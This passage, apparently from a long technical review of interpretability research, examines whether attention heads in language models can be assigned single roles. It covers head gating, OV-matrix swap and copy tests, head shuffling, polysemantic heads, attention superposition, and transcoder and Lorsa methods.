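| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

On syntax, 59.2 percent of heads also counted as interfering in at least one fit, so more than a quarter of all the model's heads must be in both groups. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that are each enough for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure, but the result is a strong reason not to assign a role to a head after one fit.

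A head's role also depends on how the prompt presents the task. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on attention heads to preserve a model's ability to learn from examples while disrupting its ability to follow instructions. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98 to 92 percent when the prompt gave examples, but from 98 to 0 percent when it gave an instruction. A test that used only example prompts would have missed most of the gates' effect on this task.

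Causal head gating shows which heads matter, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show why they matter or what they compute. Each gate scales the head's whole output, so the method can't separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the OV circuit.

### Equal damage and different jobs

Even an accurate measure of damage wouldn't show that two heads do the same thing. A model can fail at the recipient task because it has lost the right name, because it can no longer detect which name appeared twice, or because the removal disrupted something much more general, and the damage could be equally large in each case. Testing whether one head can replace another requires a different experiment, such as swapping their weights.

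Gong and colleagues tested this problem with real heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt the task and changed the model's output. They then removed each set and looked for backups. The score for finding the documented backups was about 0.94 after removing the name movers, but averaged only 0.40 after removing the matched sets, slightly worse than chance. Removing the matched sets did similar damage but did not make the model rely more on the backup name movers.

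## Tests that exchange heads or their parts

If two heads do the same job, a researcher should be able to exchange them, or parts of them, without changing the model's behaviour. Exchanging two whole heads in one layer tests nothing, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. Exchanging only their OV matrices can't reveal a difference between heads that share an attention pattern.

### Swapping and copying OV matrices

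Let heads 1 and 2 be in the same layer, with attention patterns A_1 and A_2 and OV matrices W_1 and W_2. Together they contribute

A_1 ⊗ W_1 + A_2 ⊗ W_2

and after a swap of OV matrices they contribute

A_1 ⊗ W_2 + A_2 ⊗ W_1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change in the layer's output:

−(A_1 − A_2) ⊗ (W_1 − W_2)

This holds in a standard layer without freezing anything, because both heads compute their queries and keys before either one writes.

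The change is zero if either factor is zero, so a swap has no effect if the OV matrices match. It also has no effect if the patterns match, however different the OV matrices are. Likewise, if the patterns match across a larger group of heads in one layer, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output, so exchanging those matrices changes nothing. Swapping the QK circuits instead gives the same result, because each pattern again ends up paired with the other head's OV matrix.

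Copying does better. If head 2 receives a copy of head 1's OV matrix and head 1 keeps its own, the layer's output changes by

A_2 ⊗ (W_1 − W_2)

Every row of A_2 sums to 1, so A_2 is never zero, and the change is zero for all inputs only if the OV matrices are equal. The researcher has to copy the value and output matrices together, because each one alone depends on the head's internal coordinates.

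The extreme case is W_1 = I and W_2 = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Head 1 writes what it reads, and head 2 writes the negative. A real head has too low a rank for this, but it could do the same within a subspace. Suppose both heads have the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 from "the cat sat", so that each reads the average vector (0.2, 0.9).

| Intervention | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total |
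|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.2, −0.9) | (0, 0) |
| Swap the OV matrices | (−0.2, −0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| Copy head 1's into head 2 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.4, 1.8) |
| Copy head 2's into head 1 | (−0.2, −0.9) | (−0.2, −0.9) | (−0.4, −1.8) |

The swap does not detect the difference at all, although the heads do opposite things. If head 2 instead had the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would read (0.7, 0.4), and the swap would change the total from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5). A swap detects different OV matrices only to the extent that the attention patterns also differ.

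Heads in different layers behave differently, because the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Suppose head 1 comes first, the patterns are frozen, and the model has no other components. Swapping the OV matrices then changes the output by

−(A_1 − A_2) ⊗ (W_1 − W_2) + A_2 A_1 ⊗ (W_1 W_2 − W_2 W_1)

With matching patterns, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, because the product of two matrices generally depends on their order. I and −I commute, so even this swap would not distinguish them. In a real model, the swap would change the residual stream that components between the two layers read, and it could change later attention patterns.

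If swapping two heads' OV matrices across layers hurts the model's performance, the matrices must differ, since swapping identical matrices would change nothing. The heads could still do the same job, because the two layers might represent the same information in different directions, so that each matrix works only in its own layer.

### Shuffling within groups of heads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, shuffled parts of heads in ten language models, from GPT-2 to models with about 9 billion parameters. Their procedure was:

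1. Rank all heads by their previous-token scores and, separately, by their induction scores, using 100 sequences that each repeat a block of 25 random tokens.
2. Multiply the QK matrix of each leading induction head by the OV matrix of each leading previous-token head. Keep the pairs whose product has a strong diagonal, meaning that the average diagonal entry is at least 2.3 standard deviations above the average entry. Keep at most ten heads of each kind.
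3. Shuffle the QK matrices among the induction heads, or the OV matrices among the previous-token heads.
4. For comparison, replace each of those matrices with one from a random head outside the group.
5. Show the model three copies of a random block, and measure the probability it gives to the correct tokens in the third copy.

Shuffling matrices within a group lowered the probability of the correct token mildly, while bringing in matrices from outside the group lowered it a lot. Song and colleagues chart the sizes of these effects. They found similar results when the model had to repeat words in capitals, name the recipient in a sentence, or learn categories from examples.

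They report that the screening left an average of 9 previous-token heads and 7 induction heads per model. The lists in their appendix average 7 previous-token heads and about 9 induction heads, so they may have switched the two figures.

The results support a shared link between the two groups. A strong diagonal means that an induction head's keys can pick up what a previous-token head writes. If the link still works after heads within each group swap matrices, it probably runs through directions of the residual stream that many of them use. In a separate test, Song and colleagues estimated these directions, which they call a "bridge", from the induction heads' QK matrices. They then edited the QK matrices of the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores. Copying accuracy fell mildly when those heads could read only the bridge and heavily when they could not read it. In GPT-2,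 the bridge had 50 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

The shuffle is much weaker evidence that the previous-token heads all carry the same information. These heads have similar patterns, so after a shuffle their outputs still add up to nearly the same total, though they are written in different layers. A component that reads the stream after all of them would receive almost the same information as before, even if every head carried something different. Replacing the matrices with outside ones changes the total, so the two results could differ even if the heads' OV matrices did not resemble each other.

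The test is more informative than this argument alone suggests, because some heads that read the previous-token heads' output come before the last of those heads. GPT-2's ten selected previous-token heads are spread from layer 1 to layer 9, and its induction heads are in layers 5 to 9. An induction head in layer 5 can read only what the previous-token heads in earlier layers have written, so its input depends on which OV matrices are placed in those layers. The mild loss is some evidence that the matrices can substitute for one another in this role.

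How much the test can reveal varies between models:

- Falcon-7B has only one selected previous-token head, so shuffling its OV matrix changes nothing. Its ten induction heads are all in layer 5, where shuffling QK circuits is equivalent to shuffling OV matrices. If the ten heads attend alike on repeated tokens, the shuffle has to be nearly harmless.
- Mistral-7B has two selected previous-token heads, in layers 11 and 17, and its induction heads are in layers 12 and 18. Swapping the two OV matrices is a real test here, because the heads in layer 12 can read only the first. But a random shuffle of two items leaves both in place half the time, unless the researcher rules that out.

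Song and colleagues screened the heads and kept only those whose matrices already fitted the link, so the result doesn't extend to every head that attends to the previous token.

None of their experiments, including those in the appendix, shuffles the induction heads' own OV matrices. An induction head that receives another's QK matrix still writes through its own OV matrix. A group that mixed copying heads with the "anti-copying" heads that Olsson and colleagues found could easily pass the QK shuffle, because every head would still attend to B and then raise or lower B's logit as before. The QK shuffle suggests that induction heads find B in interchangeable ways, but it doesn't show that they do the same thing with it.

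These findings could be consistent with the near-chance overlap that Bushnaq and colleagues found between the subspaces of previous-token heads. In Song and colleagues' idealised model, each OV matrix is a shared low-rank part plus noise that differs between heads. If the "noise" also carries useful information, previous-token heads could be interchangeable for induction and still differ in most of the information they move. This is a guess, because the two studies examined different models.

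### Exchanging connections between circuits

Researchers can also exchange the connections between heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the connections that support copying. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The task was always the same, but the words came either from a single one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixture of all four.

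An automated method removed connections one at a time if doing so changed the output by less than a threshold. The remaining connections are called a circuit. Three runs for each pairing of five models with five word sets gave 75 circuits.

Two circuits from different word sets shared, on average, 37 to 76 percent of the connections found in either one, depending on the model. Circuits from the same word set overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more. Someone comparing the circuit diagrams might conclude from their differences that the models copy rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

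To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five word sets. They then added the connections found for only one set, and measured how much this improved accuracy on that set and on the others. If the added connections were specialised, they would help mainly on the set they were found for.

| Model | Gain on own word set | Gain on other word sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
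| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The connections helped almost as much on words the search had not selected them for, while the same number of random connections added at most 0.028. The apparent specialisation came mostly from the search, which had to select from many interchangeable connections.

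To check that the test could show low transfer when mechanisms really differ, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The models copied from the prompt under one rule and used a memorised table under the other. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the ten models. In those six, the ratio between rules was about −6 percent, so connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

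In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same word set. Under the place standard, two heads could therefore seem to have different sources and readers simply because a search kept different connections on different runs. The study compares whole circuits, however, so high transfer doesn't show that any two heads are interchangeable.

The same limit applies to its interchange interventions. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual vector at the final position with one from a prompt that used words of a different frequency, and checked whether the model then produced the other prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94 percent of the time, and swaps between frequency bands worked as well as swaps within one. But these results are for each model's best layer, which in three of the five models was the last, where the vector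 at the final position already largely determines the prediction. The result is good evidence that the models represent the answer in a common format, but it gives little evidence about which heads produced the answer, because the swap replaces the combined output of all the earlier components.

They also labelled heads by where they attend. For example, they counted a head as a previous-token head if it gave the previous token at least 20 percent of its attention and this score stood out from the head's other scores. Halving or doubling the cutoffs changed between 7 and 35 percent of the labels. Some broader conclusions still held, including that previous-token heads were over-represented in the shared part of the circuits at every cutoff, though not always significantly. Because the cutoffs partly determine which heads are in a group, an exchange test that picks its heads by label should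 be repeated with different cutoffs.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

The experiments so far exchange parts between heads or circuits. Another kind takes a head's output from one prompt and inserts it into a different prompt, to test whether the head carries the same usable information in both. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

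The study first looked for heads with three properties. Removing the head hurt performance on one type of question more than on the others, a simple classifier could identify the type of question from the head's output, and restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repaired the damage. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the head carries the requested computation.

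Removing five of Qwen's heads for time questions cut the probability of the right answer to less than a sixth of its former value, and restoring the leading head at the prompt's positions repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt that asked for times to be added and inserted it into one that asked for subtraction. This raised the probability of the addition prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.4, but inserting the output from a prompt that asked for the same computation in a different form raised it by a factor of about 3.8. The head had moved general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the head is in the first layer, where a head can read only the tokens and their positions.

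Other heads repaired even more of the damage but had almost no effect on the second prompt, or pushed it the wrong way:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the first prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
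| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Restoring a head's output therefore shows that the model needs it on that prompt, but not that the output means the same thing elsewhere.

The negative results also have limits. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The second prompt also contained an explicit instruction, which other heads could pass on after the exchange. In a check on Qwen, a vector known to represent a task raised success from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. A head's output might therefore contain a computation but fail to override the prompt.

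Transfer between prompts sometimes works. Feucht and colleagues moved a word's meaning into another prompt by inserting the outputs of 80 concept heads together. Moving the outputs of one head, or even five, may not be enough when many heads share the information.

### Shuffling labels instead of weights

A permutation test shuffles the labels attached to measurements without changing the model. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) used one in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* to test whether a head keeps its role when a model uses it repeatedly. A looped model sends its residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token, so each head in the block acts once per pass. A head could attend to the previous token on the first pass and to a distant fact on the third.

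For each head in the block's last layer, they used eight statistics to summarise where it attended on each pass. They then divided the distance a head's statistics moved between passes by the distance between different heads. A ratio near 0 means that a head's role is stable, and a ratio near 1 means that a head differs from itself across passes as much as it differs from other heads. Across eight models, the ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44.

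Shuffling the head labels within each pass tests whether chance could explain this. If heads had no stable identity, the real labels should do no better than the shuffled ones, but they did better in every model and on all five datasets. The test needs a reasonable number of heads to be convincing. With three heads and two passes, for example, there are only six ways to match the labels, so the correct one would come out best by luck one time in six.

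"No stable identity" is easy to reject, because a head can change a good deal and still resemble itself more than it resembles its neighbours. In Ouro-1.4B, the model with the ratio of 0.44, nearly half the movement was a drift that all the heads shared. Removing the drift lowered the ratio to 0.24.

The statistics describe only attention, so the test can't show whether a head's output has the same effect on each pass. But in a looped model, a head's OV matrix is the same on every pass by construction. A head whose pattern also stays the same therefore meets the pattern-and-OV standard across passes. It may still fail the effect and place standards, like the previous-token head in the earlier example, which we moved to a later layer.

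### A design for a more decisive test

None of these experiments directly tests whether two heads with the same attention pattern can do each other's work. Copying OV matrices could, with suitable controls. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two heads in the same layer whose patterns match on one set of texts, and measure how well the patterns match on several other sets.
2. Swap the OV matrices. With matching patterns this should have almost no effect, so it checks the match and not the OV matrices.
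3. Copy the OV matrix of each head into the other, one direction at a time.
4. Remove each head alone, and double each head's output alone. With a shared pattern, copying head 1's matrix into head 2 is the same as doubling head 1 and deleting head 2, so these runs show which change did the damage.
5. Repeat the copies with OV matrices from random heads in the same layer, after scaling them so that their outputs have the same average length.
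6. Repeat the main runs with the other heads' outputs held fixed, because other heads may compensate for the change.

A researcher can do this during a run, without editing the model's weights, by computing head 1's values, mixing them using head 2's attention weights, and applying head 1's output matrix. This also works in models where several heads share a value matrix, and it doesn't change the other heads that share it.

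The random heads in step 5 should also be about as important as the original pair, measured by how much damage removing them does. Song and colleagues compared their shuffles with matrices from random outside heads, which may write much longer or shorter vectors, so some of the damage could come from the change in length alone. A second control keeps head 1's OV matrix but applies a random rotation to its outputs, which preserves the length of every output and destroys its meaning.

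The test also needs pairs with a known answer. Splitting a head into two, each with the original pattern and the original OV matrix scaled by one half, produces an identical pair. Copying between the two should change nothing, so any effect would point to a bug.

In GPT-2 small, the name mover L10H0 and the negative name mover L10H7 are a pair that differs within the same layer. Copying L10H0's OV matrix into L10H7 should raise the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Swapping the two heads' OV matrices should have a much smaller effect, though probably not zero, because their attention patterns match only approximately and their outputs differ so much. The swap should matter more on ordinary text, where L10H7 selects its target by its own rule.

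The texts should include repeated random tokens, ordinary prose, code, and a task that depends on the heads in question, because the choice of text can decide the result. When Song and colleagues removed 50 induction heads, models still did well on recipient sentences with ordinary names, but much worse when symbols replaced the names. An exchange test that used only the ordinary sentences might make induction heads look interchangeable, because models can do well on those sentences without them.

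Before running the experiment, the researcher should decide how small an effect must be to count as harmless. One reasonable rule is that the whole confidence interval must fall below a tenth of the damage from removing both heads. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one.

The results would then mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
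|---|---|
| Removing both heads does damage, but the swap and both copies are harmless | The heads are interchangeable on these texts |
| The swap is harmless, but both copies do damage | The heads attend alike but write different things that matter |
| Only copying head 2's matrix into head 1 does damage | Head 1 can cover for head 2, but not the reverse |
| The swap does damage | The patterns don't match well enough on these texts, and the OV matrices differ |
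| Copies from random heads are harmless too | The task doesn't depend on what these heads write, or other components compensate |
| Results differ between sets of texts | The heads are interchangeable only on some kinds of text |

In the second case, the researcher needs the removal and doubling runs. If doubling head 1 does as much damage as copying its matrix into head 2, the model may just be sensitive to the strength of head 1's signal, and the researcher can't yet conclude that the model needed head 2 to contribute something different.

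The same measurements can test a label for a whole group. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and three of them are labelled previous-token heads. The researcher copies OV matrices between every pair of heads in the layer, then averages the damage within the labelled group and within every other set of three. There are 220 sets of three in all, so the labelled group would show the least damage by chance with probability 1 in 220. Copying OV matrices between unimportant heads would also do little damage, so the comparison should include only sets whose removal hurts the model about equally.

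## When a single head is the wrong unit

Exchange tests, like ablations and pattern scores, treat the head as the thing to classify. But a layer has separate heads because its designers divided it that way, and training need not give each head exactly one job. There are three different ways in which the head could be the wrong unit:

- A polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs.
- Several heads may share a job that none of them does alone. Attention superposition is a stronger claim, that a layer fits in more jobs than it has heads by letting them overlap.
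- A job may have high rank, so that a short label such as "copies names" leaves out most of it, even if a single head does the whole job.

Any of these can be true without the others. Researchers call the jobs themselves "attentional features" or "attention units".

### How a head can keep several jobs apart

A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose its activation is 2 on both French text and DNA sequences. It adds 2w in both cases, so a later component can't tell them apart unless the outputs of other neurons differ. In that case, the neurons represent French jointly, which is called superposition.

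Luger and colleagues point out that a head doesn't need this help, because its output can vary in many directions. For example, a head with d_head = 2 might compute the value (1, 0) for one job and (0, 1) for another. It then writes the first column of W_O for the first job and the second column for the second. If the columns are at right angles, a later component can read along one of them and ignore the other job completely.

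The jobs of a polysemantic head have to share one softmax. If two jobs require attention from the same position to different places, each takes weight from the other. The head should therefore work best when its jobs arise at different tokens.

The clearest example that Luger and colleagues found fits this description. It is the line-width head mentioned earlier, from Claude Haiku 3.5, and it has three behaviours:

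| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years, which the tokenizer splits | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Long words, which the tokenizer splits | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

For line breaks, the head works with heads in the previous layer that count characters. In the case of years, the target is the preceding token, so on a text full of dates this head could be mistaken for a previous-token head.

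To check that the behaviours differ inside the head, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the leading directions, the queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers had labelled the behaviours by simple rules about tokens, without using the analysis.

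Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that this head is polysemantic, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses. The directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention scores. A stronger test would be to find weights for three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original head. They also haven't determined whether other heads share any of the three behaviours, so this head could be in superposition too.

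Even the behaviour with years has an unexplained limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features they had examined suggested this.

Other heads seem to be polysemantic too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Earlier researchers found that these heads also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons.

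### One behaviour that looks like many

A head can also appear to do many things because nobody has found the right description of the one thing it does. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that answers multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. Luger and colleagues found that none of the texts on which this head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers.

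They broke its attention scores into pairs of features, an approach that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had used to explain attention patterns. Different tasks involved entirely different features. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for example, was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. This looks like a polysemantic head, but three observations suggest otherwise:

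- The queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, with no clusters.
- In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copies whatever content is at the attended token.
- The key matrix brings together features that are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. The features that end up closest to "correct answer" also mark content as relevant, but in other settings. The query matrix does something similar.

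For comparison, the features most strongly linked to a year feature in the line-width head were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour: finding content the model has marked as relevant and repeating it. They aren't fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text. Their caution seems right, since "repeats relevant content" could describe many heads.

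A third head in the same model falls between these two. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This follows from the weights, in which a country's query vector had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. Yet many of the ordinary texts on which the head is active don't fit this rule, so the researchers think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

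In one of those texts, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the unrelated word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between countries, as it did with the cities, but nobody could have seen this from the attended token.

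### Toy models of attention superposition

The first evidence that several heads can share a function came from toy models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer transformers trained on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appear more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form A … B → C, where the model should predict C at B if A appeared earlier.

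Some skip-trigrams conflict. In the earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", attending to "keep" doesn't determine which ending a head should write. Anthropic's researchers call such skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent". When they trained models on more of these skip-trigrams than the models had heads, each one was spread over at least two heads. They interpreted this as attention superposition and warned against studying one head in isolation.

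In July 2023 they revised this interpretation, because two heads turned out to be enough. Greenspan and Wynroe describe the solution in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. One head always writes the prediction, and the other cancels it unless the shared earlier token is present. For "keep", it could work like this:

| Text | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 writes | Result |
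|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | in | + mind | keep | Nothing | "mind" rises |
| keep … at | at | + bay | keep | Nothing | "bay" rises |
| in, with no "keep" | in | + mind | in | − mind | No change |

Head 1 is a copying head and head 2 is a negative copying head. Two heads can handle many rules this way, and each has a clear job, so the Anthropic researchers concluded that the example was more like building a complex feature from simple ones than like superposition. It is another case where a shared attention pattern is misleading, because without "keep" the two heads attend to the same token but write opposite outputs.

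Greenspan and Wynroe proposed a different pressure towards superposition. In their "OV-coherent" case, the current token stays the same, and the right prediction depends on a combination of earlier tokens. In a one-layer model, each earlier token supplies a fixed vector to a given head, and the other tokens can change only that vector's weight. This makes it hard for a single head to represent a prediction that depends jointly on two earlier tokens, which favors spreading the rule over several heads.

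Anthropic's researchers returned to the problem in January 2024 with a constructed case. As He and colleagues describe it, five attention units share two heads, and each unit can have its own mixture of the two heads' attention patterns. The five mixtures are like five arrows in a plane. They can't all be at right angles to one another, so the units interfere, but the interference does little harm if the units are rarely active together. This is superposition in the full sense, with more units than heads. The case shows that such an arrangement is possible, but it doesn't show that language models use it.

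### One job that needs two heads

Heads can also share a job when a model has plenty of them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Each token is a clue to the hidden state, and the model has to combine the clues to predict the next token.

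The process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The researchers worked out how an attention layer should weight a clue from n positions back if it has to treat each clue independently. The weight is proportional to

ζⁿ, where ζ = 1 − 3x

If x = 0.15, then ζ = 0.55, and the weights for one, two and three positions back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. One head can produce these weights with attention that fades with distance. The trained models did this, and their attention hardly depended on what the tokens were.

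If x = 0.45, the process tends to leave its current state, so a clue for a state one step ago counts against that state now. Here ζ = −0.35, and the weights are −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. One head can't produce these alternating signs because attention weights are never negative. Models with two heads matched the theory, while models with one head learned an incomplete version of the solution and predicted less well. In the predicted solution, one head covers the even distances and the other covers the odd distances, and for any given token they write vectors in opposite directions.

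The two heads differ in both attention pattern and output, but neither does a complete job alone. Because they do one job together, there is no superposition. A researcher who sorted them individually would have to explain two strange zigzag patterns instead of one simple rule about fading evidence.

### Two heads that share two jobs

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the question to several jobs at once. Its training sequences depend on several independent hidden factors. The researchers know exactly how a model should update its prediction for each factor, and the models represent each factor in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

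Some heads specialise in one factor, but others combine to handle a single factor, and others contribute to several. Which arrangement emerges depends on the eigenvalues of the process (such as ζ above), the number of heads, and how training proceeds. The correct predictions fix only the heads' total contribution to each factor, and that total can be split among the heads in many ways. Individual heads can therefore look uninterpretable even when their sum matches the theory precisely.

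To recover that sum, the researchers define "effective subspace attention", a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices route into one factor's subspace. In the simplest case, each head's OV matrix multiplies a factor's vector by a number c. One could then write the effective attention from position i to position j, for factor f, as

E_f(i, j) = Σ_h c_{h,f} A^h_ij

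with a sum over heads h. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, this number can be negative.

Suppose one factor needs weights of 0.7ⁿ at distance n and another needs (−0.7)ⁿ. Apart from a sink with a zero value vector, head 1 attends only to even distances and head 2 only to odd ones. Both heads multiply the first factor by 2. For the second factor, head 1 multiplies by 2 and head 2 by −2.

| Positions back | Head 1's attention | Head 2's attention | Effective attention, first factor | Effective attention, second factor |
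|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

Both factors depend on both heads. The first factor's smooth decay appears only in the sum of the two heads' patterns. Ablating either head would damage both predictions, so ablation would not show that there are two separate tasks. There is no superposition here, since there are as many heads as tasks.

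### Learning units that can span heads

Nobody knows the right units in a language model in advance, so researchers try to learn them. One method is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. An attention-output sparse autoencoder does this for the combined output of a layer's heads. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, researchers used these autoencoders to study the recipient circuit in GPT-2 and found causally meaningful intermediate variables.

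Many of the resulting features draw on several heads, which He and colleagues count as evidence for attention superposition. But two heads could write along the same direction for unrelated reasons, and the autoencoder would still learn one feature. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, add that each head's share of a feature varies from prompt to prompt, and that the method doesn't help explain how attention patterns form.

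The opposite choice is to tie each feature to one head from the start. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by using a separate encoder for each head. This keeps the heads from becoming entangled while the features are learned, but a function spread over several heads would show up as several features.

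In 2025 Jermyn and colleagues compared the two choices directly, using what they call multi-token transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate part of a model using sparse features. Theirs imitates a layer in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position and computes how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns. The transcoder uses it to move the feature's activity to other positions.
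3. A decoder adds a fixed direction to the output for each feature that arrives.

The pattern for feature f is

A_f = Σ_h ℓ_{f,h} A_h

where the numbers ℓ_{f,h} are the feature's "head loadings". They can be negative, so a feature can attend to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues saw this often and suggest that it might detect changes from one token to the next, much as an edge detector does in an image.

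Transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model, learned many features that were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Versions trained with each feature limited to one head usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

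Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. Duplication between heads could explain part of the result. If two induction heads both copy the word "you", an unrestricted transcoder needs one feature for this and a restricted one needs two, even though each head makes sense alone. Duplication explains the messier features less well, since it should produce clean copies. Those features may be better evidence than the numbers, although the judgement that they are messier rests on the researchers' own inspection.

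Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layer 4, of layer 10, and of both together. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that jobs span layers. But heads in both layers read the same residual stream, so their value vectors could share a lot of information even if the heads attended to different places.

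### Whether where and what go together

An attention unit has two parts, where it attends and what it moves. If these were independent, one could ignore attention when finding the features a layer moves and lose nothing. Jermyn and colleagues tested this independence in two ways.

They first took features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and, for each text, looked at the head that moved the feature most. The transcoder's features were somewhat cleaner, which they treat as weak evidence that the two parts are coupled. They then trained a model in which an autoencoder alone chose the features and a separate decoder had to move each one through a single head. Its features were much harder to interpret than those of a transcoder that learned both parts together. Its error was slightly lower than the transcoder's when very few features were active, but similar or much higher otherwise.

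They conclude that the two parts are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together. This counts equally against sorting by attention pattern alone and sorting by OV matrix alone.

An attention pattern doesn't determine what a unit moves, even when the two are coupled. Jermyn and colleagues often found several features with nearly identical head loadings, and therefore nearly identical attention patterns. These features must differ in what they move. Induction features formed such clusters, as did features for delimiters and for code.

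### Thousands of smaller heads

The transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, whereas low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from He and colleagues, learns new ones. Lorsa replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, and only the few most active contribute at any position. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its OV matrix has rank 1. Groups of small heads share a QK circuit to save parameters.

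| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

The small heads include finer versions of known kinds, such as induction for last names, induction in Italian, and copy suppression. They scored similarly to sparse autoencoder features on an automated test of how well a language model could explain them. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3, and about the same in 15.

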